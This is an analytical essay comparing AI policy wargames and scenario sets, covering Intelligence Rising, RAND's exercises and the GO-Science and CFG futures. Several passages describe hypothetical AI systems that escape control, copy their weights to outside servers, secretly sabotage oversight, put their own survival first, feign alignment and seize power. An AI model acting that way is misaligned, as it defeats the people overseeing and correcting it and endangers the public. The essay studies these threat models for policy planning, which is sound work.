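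The DigiChina discussion also mentions press reports that Beijing may restrict access to Chinese open-source models, which anyone can currently download. Dean expected China to keep sharing its methods until it had nearly caught up with the United States. If Beijing restricted access while China was still seven to nine months behind, that would mean Chinese leaders value secrecy more than he assumed, or that they are worried about what the models can do.

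## Games played by officials and experts

In a tabletop exercise, different people decide what Washington, Beijing and the companies do, whereas in a written scenario the same few authors decide for all of them. The players want different things and can keep secrets from one another, and even the game's designer doesn't know the outcome in advance.

Each player or small team takes a role, such as the US President or the head of an AI company, and pursues goals that the other players may not know about. Each turn can represent anything from a week to two years. During a turn, the players negotiate and choose what to do. A referee, usually called the facilitator, then decides what happens, using written rules, dice, personal judgement or some mixture. The next turn usually starts from there. After the game, the players discuss what they did and why in a debrief. A record of all the turns is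 a scenario that the players and facilitator created together.

TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game of Intelligence Rising in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. Early on, with the story set in 2026, the American team blocked all chip exports to China. The facilitator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan more likely. The teams kept racing to build AGI, and none of them spent anything on safety research that turn. In 2027 one team released a powerful model without being sure it was safe. The model improved itself, escaped human control and wiped out humanity with nanotechnology.

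The players in Paris chose to ban exports, neglect safety and go ahead with the release. The consequences came from the rules and the facilitator. The players' choices are some evidence of what people in those positions might do, but the facilitator's rulings are evidence only of what the facilitator believes.

### Intelligence Rising

Shahar Avin of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and two Oxford researchers first tried an unstructured role-play about AI in 2017. Avin and other colleagues turned it into a game with rules in 2019. According to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game is meant to let decision-makers test their assumptions about how AI will develop. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024), the main account of how people play it, reviews 43 games from September 2020 to July 2024, almost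 200 hours of play.

Four teams usually play: the US government, the Chinese government, an American company such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one such as Tencent or Baidu. Each turn represents two years. In each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything its players think of, from funding scholarships to blockading Taiwan. It also divides its research capacity among the projects on a "technology tree", a chart of which discoveries lead to which. One branch covers language and knowledge of the world, and the other covers AIs that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Teams commit to their choices before they learn what the others have done, and they can keep some choices secret afterwards.

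The facilitator tracks each team's budget and its "soft", "hard" and "cyber" power, which stand for influence, military strength and hacking ability. Whether a team succeeds in stealing a rival's research, for example, depends on both sides' cyber power and on dice. New AI products create "concerns", such as disinformation or job losses, which the teams can try to reduce. The game also has a score for global stability, which in one example starts at 7 out of 10 and falls to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

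Radically transformative AI, the designers' term for AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did, is at the top of the tree. A team that deploys it rolls dice to find out whether it is safe. Several teams often deploy it on the same final turn, and each rolls separately. One unsafe system is enough to make the ending bad. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is 64 percent with two systems and 51 percent with three.

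### Patterns in 43 races

Five of the 43 games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. Of the rest, think tanks and charities accounted for seven games, university courses for seven, other training courses for six and student groups for six. AI companies played four and insurance companies two. There is no category for government, though three games are listed under "other".

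The evidence consists mainly of what three facilitators remembered. They filled in a form after only 17 of the games and wrote reports for clients after about a quarter. For the study, a fourth author who had not run any games gave each facilitator the forms from their own games as a reminder. Each facilitator then listed patterns alone, and the three sorted their lists together into 12 groups. The study therefore mostly describes how common a pattern was with words such as "often" and "usually" rather than counts.

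Theft was one of the most common events in the games. Governments hacked companies, bribed their staff and sabotaged research, and companies spied too. Late in the game, one alliance often led in research while the other led in cyber power, so the latter alliance could steal what it had failed to build. Players who had focused on getting ahead realized only at the end that they had never secured their work. *AI 2027* includes a similar theft, but much earlier in the race.

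Companies spent a good deal of time persuading governments that AI safety mattered, then put most of their own capacity into making AI more capable. In almost every game, when a team was about to deploy radically transformative AI, the facilitator offered it the choice to wait because of safety concerns. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that no team chose to wait, although many players knew the risks well. Some games included a pause before anyone had built such a system, and those games often ended better, but the facilitators thought these pauses were perhaps less realistic.

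The American company usually sided with Washington and the Chinese one with Beijing. The two Chinese teams often sat at the same table and planned together unprompted. When one alliance came close to transformative AI, the other quite often attacked to stop it, using hackers, military force or, in a few games, nuclear weapons. The facilitators think the losing side felt justified in attacking because no treaty protected its independence, so it saw a rival's success as the end of its state.

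Taiwan was important in many games but did not decide their outcomes. In about a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize TSMC's chip factories. The invasion set American companies back significantly and made the world less stable, but research continued.

The teams rarely agreed to slow down AI development or to develop AI jointly. When they signed an agreement, the facilitator could secretly ask each team whether it would comply, and made cheating harder if the teams had put effort into inspections. Usually at least one team with a large research capacity cheated anyway.

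Some of the patterns come partly from the rules. Governments lagged behind companies in most games, but the designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early. American players spent many turns on elections because the rules require one every second turn. Nationalising a company was harder for the American team because facilitators added checks to represent Congress and the courts. These assumptions are reasonable, but playing the game cannot confirm them. No rule required teams to cheat or refuse to wait, so those choices are more informative, although the victory conditions did encourage teams to compete.

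The designers also made research in the game move faster than they expected it to in reality, partly to unsettle players. By 2024 they had found, to their chagrin, that the game's pace was more accurate than their own estimates.

### A simulated meeting of the National Security Council

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises involve much more discussion and less play. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour meeting that needs no preparation. Ten to 16 people act as the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the senior officials who advise the President on national security. The facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor.

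In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. The players ask questions, discuss courses of action that their fictional staff have drawn up, and recommend one to the President. In the second turn, the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and they do the same. The facilitator then asks the players what they now think of their first decision. Some groups also work out what the government could have done before the crisis began.

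RAND writes both turns in advance, so nothing the players recommend in the first alters the second. In Gruetzemacher and colleagues' classification, that makes the format closer to a "decision game", in which people respond to a situation and discuss their reasons, than to a full tabletop exercise. A RAND exercise can show what experienced people ask for when they have to decide quickly, but not whether their recommendations would have worked. RAND's notetakers record the judgements on which decisions depended, the capabilities players wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or prepared response plans, they wanted to have ready.

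RAND keeps the format short so it can run the games with many groups. RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios by October 2025, with more than 1,400 player-hours, or 13 or 14 people per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes using the method in Germany, the Netherlands and France, where 15 to 20 senior officials at a time played members of a cabinet.

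RAND publishes the results for each scenario in a separate report, and all the reports share the title *Infinite Potential*. The first covered Two Moonshots, and Girven said later reports would include ones on Cyber Surprise and Robot Insurgency.

### Two Moonshots

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of Two Moonshots. The game opens with intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it regards as AGI and asks the government for direct support.

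Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims for itself. They then debated what was holding American companies back. Many favoured capital investment and looser energy regulation, and some suggested giving companies access to sensitive or even classified data.

Players disagreed more deeply over whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage. Those who thought it would wanted a fast, aggressive response that bypassed the government's normal procedures, and they considered more seriously steps that could destabilise relations with China. Players who worried more about AI's danger to humanity were willing to give up some of America's lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing. Predd and colleagues also attribute some of the disagreement to differing definitions of AGI, since players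 who pictured different technologies thought they had different amounts of time.

In *AI 2027*, all the senior officials hold roughly the same view, that a small lead in AI is decisive. RAND's players faced a similar race and disagreed about this. Their disagreement suggests that a real President would hear conflicting advice, though it doesn't show which view is right.

### Robot Insurgency

In Robot Insurgency, a cyberattack takes over vehicles, drones, robots and control systems for water and power, and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that the attackers are AI agents that no one controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to seize factories, and they don't communicate.

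In the first turn, the right response depended on who had carried out the attack. If it was China, players said, the attack was an act of war that called for a forceful response, including moves to forestall Chinese action around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, the United States would want China in a broad coalition. If it was a rogue AI, the two countries would need to lock down their networks together immediately. Because the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help, all four groups discussed investing in ways to trace an AI attack to its source. They also looked for measures that would help regardless of who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and hardening military communications.

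Players wanted to shut down dangerous machines selectively, but doubted that the government knew where they all were or could get their manufacturers to cooperate in time. Their ideas for stopping the AI itself ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics over a wide area. One group pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the phone and internet connections everyone was counting on to organise a response.

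Smith and colleagues list five playbooks that these discussions called for:

| Playbook | What the players wanted it to settle |
|---|---|
| Public messaging | What to tell people, and whether to ask them to help |
| Diplomatic channels | How to get other countries to act together within days |
| Targeted shutdown | Which infrastructure to switch off, and how to do so without a catastrophe for residents |
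| Continuity of AI research | How to keep developing AI for cyberdefence during an attack |
| Rules of engagement | How to deal with a hostile AI, which no existing rules cover |

These are titles for plans that someone still has to write, and the players disagreed about what some of the plans should contain. In the two groups that discussed the public, some players wanted civilians to destroy machines that might be dangerous. Others replied that this could wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

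The four groups were also very different:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Senior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Junior analysts from RAND or elsewhere | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 |

Analysts filled 33 of the 50 places. Only the fourth run was made up entirely of people who had worked in government, and nine of the 12 players in the third were junior analysts. Points that came up in all four runs, such as the wish for a back channel to Beijing, are therefore more persuasive than those that came up in only one or two.

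### Viral Uplift

RAND has reported more runs of Viral Uplift than of the other two scenarios. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs with 119 players. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while several states and other groups race to obtain similar weapons.

Players disagreed about whether AI strengthens existing biological threats or changes them completely. They also disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people likely to misuse them, and how much scientific and commercial progress to give up for security. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They also wanted to monitor the spread of these capabilities and strengthen intelligence and counterintelligence.

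According to the summary in ThinkTankWeekly's *Infinite Potential* (2026), the exercises indicated that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and players consistently preferred resilience, including more medical countermeasures. Players in Robot Insurgency similarly asked for backup systems and other defences that work against any attacker. But both scenarios begin after prevention has failed, which naturally leads players to focus on coping. Players who started a year earlier might have put more effort into restricting the models.

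### The exercise behind AI 2027

The AI Futures Project ran exercises while writing *AI 2027*, and these helped make the story concrete because players ask questions that can be left out of an outline. Someone playing the President will want to know what the company has disclosed and whether the government can legally take it over, and the facilitator has to answer.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes taking part in a later session. About a dozen people sat around a conference table. One played the US President, another played a chief of staff, and one man represented the entire AI safety community. Each 30-minute round covered a few months of the story, and a facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran the game.

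Adler played the AI. Dice determined its values because the designers believe that nobody yet knows how to give an AI the values its makers intend. After a bad roll, Adler's AI was not evil, but it had to put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. It became more capable each round, including at training its successors. Adler admits that a person cannot think of the plans a superintelligence would. The facilitator can declare that the AI is brilliant, but its strategy is limited to what a human player comes up with.

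In Adler's game, AI improved at the speed forecast in *AI 2027*, a scenario that earlier exercises had helped shape. If players in later games that use this pace find that governments have too little time to react, that finding is largely a consequence of the forecast and not independent support for it.

The starting point has also moved from the original April 2027. *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, an announcement for a session in Montreal, sets it in January 2028, when a leading American company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee.

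Designers can also change what a government believes and see how the ending changes. One player has described playing in two such games. In the first, based on *AI 2040: Plan A*, a competent American government that feared AI led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China was the competent government that feared AI, the United States behaved as players expected it to, and the AIs won easily. China had little to offer the United States, which expected to win the race, and could not persuade even partners such as Brazil to support its proposal. It also had only about nine months before superintelligence arrived. Each version is a single game, and bolder Chinese players might have done better, but the contrast suggests that which country proposes a pause matters as much as whether any country wants one.

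### Escalation, deals and control of companies

All three game designs produced dangerous escalation between the United States and China, in large part because players feared what a rival's AI would make possible. In Intelligence Rising, the trailing side attacked when the leader was about to finish. In the AI Futures Project's games, China sometimes invades Taiwan, and a few games end in a world war. RAND's players couldn't start a war because the second turn was written in advance, but in Two Moonshots they were more willing to risk instability the more they believed that being first would bring a lasting advantage.

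Players in Robot Insurgency also said they would act more aggressively if they were unsure whether more attacks were coming. Better information might therefore calm a crisis even if neither side trusted the other, but it could have the opposite effect in a close race. In Intelligence Rising, a losing team could learn by spying that its rival was about to succeed, which gave the team a reason to attack.

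The games are less consistent about deals with China. RAND's players found cooperation attractive when a rogue AI threatened both countries, but found it far harder to agree on when China was a competitor in a race. Players of Intelligence Rising face both problems at once, and teams rarely reached agreements and often broke the ones they made. The facilitators concluded that a workable treaty would have to guarantee the survival of both democratic and non-democratic governments, whoever builds transformative AI first. They could not say how to make that guarantee binding, because the winner might have no reason to keep it.

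In both endings of *AI 2027*, misaligned AIs subvert the treaty. Players in Intelligence Rising faced the simpler problem of human cheating and usually failed to solve it.

The games mostly portray an American government with weak control over companies. In Intelligence Rising, the US government tended to partner with companies late in the game. The companies often kept the final decision on deploying transformative AI, while the government supplied military protection. Players very rarely used the Defense Production Act because the companies had grown so rich and influential. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the President uses the Act to merge OpenBrain's rivals into OpenBrain. China's team in Intelligence Rising took over its company far more easily, which often helped China in the race.

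RAND's players had the formal authority of senior officials but depended on companies for knowledge. In Two Moonshots, they could not tell whether a company had built AGI. In Robot Insurgency, many pointed out that AI talent is concentrated in the private sector and thought the government would need AI companies' help to understand what it was fighting. A law that lets the President seize a company would not solve this unless the government had people who could understand the company's models.

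### How much the games prove

The most obvious weakness is the small number of groups. If 47 percent of such groups would make a particular recommendation, there is a 5 percent chance that all four groups in Robot Insurgency make it (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). Unanimity among the four is therefore compatible with about half of all such groups not making the recommendation. Counting the 50 players individually does not help, because people in a group influence one another.

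The absence of delays in Intelligence Rising looks like stronger evidence. If facilitators offered the choice to delay in 40 independent games and nobody accepted, the true acceptance rate would probably be below about 7 percent. But the games were not independent, because they had the same rules and the same three facilitators, who regularly compared notes. The result is strong evidence of how people play Intelligence Rising but much weaker evidence of what a real company would do, since its chief executive would face the actual consequences of a bad outcome.

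RAND presents its findings as a first look. Smith and colleagues plan to repeat the scenarios, give some groups the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, and see which capabilities help. They intend to wait until they have enough runs before judging which policies are best. Girven describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness", which is a fair answer to anyone who wants probabilities from the games. A plan for shutting down infrastructure could be useful even if the attack in Robot Insurgency never happens. But governments have limited time and money, so they need to know which crises are likely enough to prepare for, and the games do not help with that.

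The players are also a selected group. Intelligence Rising recruited its players largely by word of mouth, and at least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to. Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that this expertise makes the moves more realistic. That is probably true of the companies' moves, since some players had seen companies make decisions at first hand. The expertise may also make players more ready to believe that transformative AI is close and would be decisive. RAND deliberately mixed technical experts with officials from other fields, though it also invited people who had shown an interest in AI.

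Players may match their roles most closely in games that the public cannot examine. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's National Security Adviser, told TIME that in 2022 he began a classified process to prepare for AGI. Officials from several departments met in the White House Situation Room and played out likely American and Chinese moves against each other. Sullivan would not disclose how the exercises ended.

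Facilitators influence the results even when they try to be neutral. The three people who ran the 43 games also designed Intelligence Rising and co-wrote the study, and they acknowledge that they pushed the stories in particular directions. A fourth person led the discussion for the study, but that could not undo rulings the three had made years earlier. The facilitators would like other teams to build and run similar games so that researchers can compare the results. RAND avoids ruling on which actions work, but its staff choose the crisis and write the options that players discuss.

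Intelligence Rising is mainly a teaching tool. TIME points out that its rules assume very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous. Ross Gruetzemacher, who ran the Paris game, hoped players would leave with "a more visceral sense of how fast things can go catastrophically wrong". A game designed to give players that sense can be good training, but its catastrophic endings are poor evidence that catastrophe is likely.

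The small number of roles is easier to defend, because the additional teams in early versions of Intelligence Rising rarely changed the outcome unless they had advanced research or direct authority over it. The designers admit that this left out start-ups, which turned out to lead much of the field. They included Microsoft as a player mainly because it had invested in OpenAI. A full-scale wargame could include more roles, but it can take a year to prepare, by which time the ranking of companies may have changed again.

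The most serious problem for any conclusion about the race is that Westerners played the Chinese leaders. None of the 43 games took place in China; 21 were in Britain, seven in the United States, seven elsewhere in Europe or in Singapore, and eight entirely online. Players generally portrayed Beijing as consistent and careful about safety, and the facilitators gradually became more open to the idea that China might win. But the facilitators concede that players who felt confident in a role did not necessarily portray it accurately. Even Americans found it hard to switch from playing a Democratic president to a Republican one, so it is difficult to trust their portrayal of the Politburo.

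The three RAND scenarios have no Chinese player, so no one can portray China inaccurately. The scenario writers decide what China does, much as in *AI 2027*, and the players' back channel to Beijing never gets a reply. Running the same scenario with Chinese specialists or former Chinese officials would better test whether anyone would answer.

Some designers have begun to use AI to play China. In *Red Kraken*, a game by the Washington think tank CSIS, an AI agent played China in a cyber conflict. It first disrupted the private contractors that supply the American military. When the Americans spread their defences widely, it switched to corrupting the data that logistics software uses to forecast demand and route cargo. CSIS compares the attack on contractors with real operations by a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft reported in 2025. Such comparisons are a useful check on tactics, and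 designers could apply them to human players too. They work less well for the most important decisions in a race to AGI, such as whether to accept a treaty or invade Taiwan, because there is no record of Chinese leaders making them under those conditions.

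## Sets of contrasting futures

A scenario set contains a handful of futures chosen to differ in the ways that matter most to a planner. Its writers usually don't guess which is most likely, whereas *AI 2027* is one detailed guess. Playing a game several times also produces different futures, but nobody has chosen them to cover the main possibilities.

### From 32 combinations to five

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science), which advises British ministers on scientific evidence, wrote its first set of scenarios quickly, to inform the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), which the government did not publish until April 2025, explains the method. With help from more than 70 experts, the team listed 27 factors that were important to the future of AI and highly uncertain. It grouped them into five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes,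 who owns it and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate.

The team described two extreme outcomes for 2030 for each of five uncertainties. At the low end of capability, generative AI improves gradually and people still oversee what it does. At the high end, AI acts without human input, improves itself and can set its own goals. The team admitted that using only two extremes was an unrealistic simplification, but it kept the number of combinations to a manageable 32 (2⁵).

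The team then used morphological analysis, which means listing the possible outcomes of several factors and checking which can occur together. It compared each outcome with every other, threw out 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent, and had experts vote on the remaining 13. The vote was meant to produce five diverse and interesting scenarios, so a scenario's inclusion is not evidence that experts thought it likely.

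A smaller example with three uncertainties shows how the check works. Suppose advanced AI is either concentrated in a few companies or open to many, security is either high or low, and cooperation between countries is either high or low, which gives eight combinations. The updated set, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), describes how the uncertainties affect one another, and two of its observations can serve as rules. Openness conflicts with high security because open models are hard to monitor and users can easily remove their safeguards. High security also conflicts with low cooperation because people develop AI all over the world, so no country can guarantee security alone.

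| Access to advanced AI | Security | Cooperation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | High | High | Keep |
| Concentrated | High | Low | Drop: security needs international standards |
| Concentrated | Low | High | Keep |
| Concentrated | Low | Low | Keep |
| Open | High | High | Drop: open models are easy to misuse |
| Open | High | Low | Drop for both reasons |
| Open | Low | High | Keep |
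| Open | Low | Low | Keep |

Each rule removes two of the eight combinations, but they overlap in one, so five remain. Applied strictly, the rules would have removed a scenario that GO-Science published, Transformation Economy, which combines concentrated AI and very low cooperation with fairly high security. GO-Science treats its observations as tendencies with exceptions, and notes, for example, that open models also let more researchers test them for flaws. Morphological analysis therefore can't prove that a future is impossible, but it makes the writers state which outcomes they think conflict, so a critic can dispute a particular pair.

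Checking pairs of outcomes saves no effort with five uncertainties that have two outcomes each, because there are 40 pairs and only 32 combinations. The method becomes useful for larger sets, such as the six uncertainties with five possible scores each in the 2026 update, which allow 15,625 combinations but only 375 pairs.

### The 2026 update

GO-Science published the update in June 2026, with entirely new evidence and new stories. It made the effect of AI on jobs a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because widely used AI might help workers or replace them. It also moved limits on computing power and data from the uncertainty about ownership to the one about capability.

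The 2023 team used only the extremes of each uncertainty to generate combinations. The new set scores each uncertainty from 1 to 5, with the ends of the scale marking the most extreme outcomes that GO-Science considers plausible by 2030. Even a capability score of 1 means AI that is far more capable than in 2026, writes nearly all code, and outperforms experts in software engineering and cybersecurity. The set therefore doesn't include a future in which AI stops improving now.

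The update also adds a fairly favourable future, Augmented Growth. GO-Science had deliberately excluded mostly favourable futures from the first set because most of its experts thought that good outcomes would need government action. Both sets leave out any new action by the British government, so that officials can add their own policies and see what difference they make.

These are the scores of the five scenarios:

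| Scenario | Capability | Open access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores are rough. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, while the scenario itself gives it a 3.

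AI progress slows after 2028 in both Slow Burn and Open Frontier. In Slow Burn, the value of AI companies falls that year, and developers turn from building better models to selling products and expanding their supply chains. Competition increasingly depends on price, which favors China because of its energy supply and factories, but the United States keeps a narrow lead. Countries launch frequent cyberattacks, but AI also helps defenders find and fix weaknesses, which prevents serious escalation.

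In Open Frontier, conflict in East Asia disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly match the best private ones, and Chinese models become the default outside the United States and Europe. Western safety rules have little influence over them. Hackers can automate campaigns that last for weeks. Occasionally an AI escapes its operators' control, runs many copies of itself and evades shutdown. In this set of scenarios, people can therefore lose control of AI long before it outperforms them at everything.

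In the scenarios Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches an average person at most cognitive tasks. In Augmented Growth, dangerous incidents lead allies, including the European Union and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), to agree on safety standards. Augmented Growth has the highest score for cooperation, yet GO-Science describes no agreement between the United States and China to limit AI. Strategic rivalry continues, countries only partly comply with international rules, and nobody can reliably check which countries are breaking them.

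Two American companies dominate the Transformation Economy, while Chinese companies and other American ones try to catch up. Much of the tension in this scenario is between the United States and countries such as Britain that depend on its technology. AI mostly does what its operators intend, but only half of the people it replaces find new work.

China is in a stronger position when progress is slow than in these two futures. That fits the AI Futures Project's view that China would benefit if takeoff came in the 2030s instead of the 2020s.

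### Take-Off

From 2029, the leading AIs in Take-Off outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI has automated AI research, so each improvement speeds up the next. The economy grows as fast as it did in the boom after the Second World War, but unemployment is above recession levels and owners of assets receive most of the gains.

In one GO-Science scenario, the leading American companies have merged into a public-private partnership that controls access to the best models. The US government gets them first, Britain and the other Five Eyes countries get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more. Major developers have stopped releasing models for anyone to download, partly to protect their weights. China has fully nationalised its AI sector and is close behind, though GO-Science does not estimate the gap in months.

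In one scenario, the rivalry between the US and China is as tense as the Cold War. Governments think that even a small lead in AI could let one country disable another's defences through cyberattacks, so they take greater risks to avoid falling permanently behind. The speed of automated decisions and uncertainty about who launched an attack make accidental war more likely.

In this future, the leading AI has acquired goals of its own during training, including resisting human control. Its operators don't know this and have given it control over critical systems. It secretly sabotages work that might limit its freedom. A leaked memo suggests that it tried to copy its weights to an outside server, but each incident looks isolated and each repair appears to work. Its reasoning has become too opaque to check, and officials who fear losing the race dismiss the warnings. A policy that required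 proof of misalignment before the government acted would never take effect.

Take-Off has a security score of 1, but its leading models resist users' attempts to bypass their safeguards while failing badly on another kind of security. GO-Science's security scale covers whether AI does what its operators intend, whether they can control and understand it, and how much people misuse it. It does not directly measure whether a company can stop a thief from copying its model, which RAND's security levels do measure.

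Much of this resembles the race ending of *AI 2027*, but happens about two years later. GO-Science describes the world of 2030 and says little about how it came about. It has no equivalent of the committee vote to continue or the dated theft of a model in *AI 2027*. It mentions only "persistent concerns" about illicit access to AI technology and tension in "strategically sensitive areas", without naming Taiwan. The government probably has diplomatic reasons to be vague, but a defence planner using the scenario would have to decide what was stolen, when, and whether Taiwan's chip factories were still running.

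Take-Off is also the only scenario with superhuman AI, and it has the lowest scores for both security and cooperation. Officials therefore can't use the set to consider superhuman AI that stays under control, or a US-China agreement reached while such AI is being built. The closest scenario in the 2023 set, Advanced AI on a Knife Edge, combined highly general AI with a safety score of 4. GO-Science lowered the score when it merged that scenario with another about unpredictable AI, which made the danger clearer but reduced the range of possibilities covered.

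### The Centre for Future Generations' five futures

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) covers several of these missing cases. It began with 25 factors and kept nine, excluding distant causes and consequences of the others. CFG classed a Chinese attack on Taiwan as a distant cause because it matters mainly through its effects on chips and on the race. It classed a decisive military advantage as a consequence of superintelligence.

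CFG thought that governments would not race without automated research. This ruled out one pair of answers to its yes-or-no questions, which eliminated a quarter of the 512 combinations, or 128 futures.

The wording of the factors affected another of CFG's exclusions. One factor is whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of its Chinese rival, and another is whether any developer in the world is at least a year ahead of everyone else. CFG thought both could be true only with an international agreement. But both would also be true if a Chinese company were at least a year ahead, since an American company that is behind still counts as "less than 1 year ahead". None of CFG's ten endings has China clearly in the lead, and the yes-or-no questions made that future easy to miss.

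CFG arranges its five main futures by whether automated research makes progress fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Each future is a dated story that starts in 2025 and splits into two endings.

| Future | The United States and China | The two endings |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Officials stop believing that AI will give either side a decisive military edge | Cheap, useful AI for everyone, or a wave of hacking with open models |
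| Big AI | China falls more than a year behind because it lacks chips | A lively economy of AI agents, or a few American companies able to put pressure on Europe |
| Diplomacy | They restrict new public releases but continue research | A treaty with licences and inspections, or a pause that weakens in 2031 |
| Arms race | China steals American model weights, then threatens Taiwan | A war, or a nuclear standoff followed by a fragile truce |
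| Take-off | China's open models nearly match America's best | Prosperity managed by AI, or AIs that seize control |

In Diplomacy, an AI called Nova copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000 before its developer shuts the copies down. The incident is small, but it frightens the public and makes AI safety a diplomatic priority. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to let their companies release more capable models, and they ban open models above a certain size. They do not limit research inside companies, because neither country could verify that the other had stopped. The agreement is much less than a pause, but the British set contains no US-China deal.

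In the Arms race scenario, Washington brings the three leading American companies into a secret project known to about 200 people, and Beijing merges its own companies into a consortium. China plans to steal an American model but waits for a better one, since it expects only one chance. It succeeds in early 2027 with help from an insider. By June it has caught up, but its chips run the stolen models poorly and it falls behind again.

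In CFG's scenario, China proposes a pause in military AI in July 2028 and links the proposal to its actions in the Taiwan Strait. The United States refuses because it can't verify compliance. CFG first assumed that a military AI race like this would lead to war. Outside experts suggested that the rivals might settle into a long standoff instead, so CFG wrote both endings. In the standoff, inspectors watch data centres and chip factories but struggle to tell ordinary commercial use from secret training. Governments end up restricting commercial AI as well.

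CFG's Take-off and GO-Science's Take-Off make opposite assumptions about open models. In GO-Science's scenario, developers stop releasing them. In CFG's, a Chinese company releases very powerful ones to counter American dominance, and terrorists use one that lacks safeguards to make a virus. The authorities narrowly prevent a pandemic.

The two endings of CFG's *Take-off* also share a history up to 2030. In one, the AIs broadly protect human welfare, though people have lost much of their influence. In the other, the AIs have only pretended to be aligned and take over in 2032. The endings of *AI 2027* divide at a committee's vote, so readers can see which decision mattered. In *Take-off*, nobody can tell in 2030 which ending is coming, and the useful decisions would have to be made years earlier.

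The stolen weights and the decision to wait for a better model closely match *AI 2027*, but the match is not independent support for either story, because Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland were among the 20 experts who advised CFG. CFG also drew on Kokotajlo's 2021 essay and used the *AI 2027* team's compute forecast as an upper limit for its own numbers. The British set overlaps less, though Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, who commented on CFG's scenarios, also advised GO-Science or reviewed its 2026 update.

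### RAND's sets

RAND's *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) described four futures that differ in who controls AI development. In the first, American companies lead, with little interference from Washington. In the second, fear of catastrophe leads the US government to take over computing resources, algorithms and talent, and other governments start their own programmes so as not to fall behind. In the third, three Chinese organisations announce a breakthrough that surprises the world. In the fourth, governments, companies and universities share resources in an international consortium.

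*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, by Pavel, Ke and colleagues (July 2025), presents the larger set, with eight futures. They differ in whether AGI development is centralised or spread among many developers, and in whether the result favours the United States. These two distinctions allow only four combinations, so the eight futures must also differ in other ways. A RAND newsletter about the study, *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), highlights three of them: Cold War 2, The New '90s and The Corked Bottle.

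Centralisation is a possible cause of a shift in power, while an advantage for the United States is a result. CFG removed results from its list of factors because they follow from everything else. RAND's choice is less tidy, but it suits an American official who wants to know which paths would strengthen the country and which would weaken it. It is less useful to officials in other countries, because a future that is good for the United States might be bad for them. In GO-Science's Transformation Economy, for instance, the United States gains a great deal and Britain becomes more dependent.

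Centralisation also means something different in each set. RAND examines how it affects the balance between countries. CFG's axis is the number of competing developers, while GO-Science's scale combines the number of companies and countries at the frontier with the price of AI and the quality of open models. A single national project would count as highly centralised within its country, but two such projects racing each other, as in CFG's Arms race, would still divide power between two countries.

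### The dispute over probabilities

GO-Science treats estimates of likelihood as outside the scope of its work. CFG considered adding them but decided not to, because it wanted policymakers to take each future seriously and think about the decisions that could lead to it.

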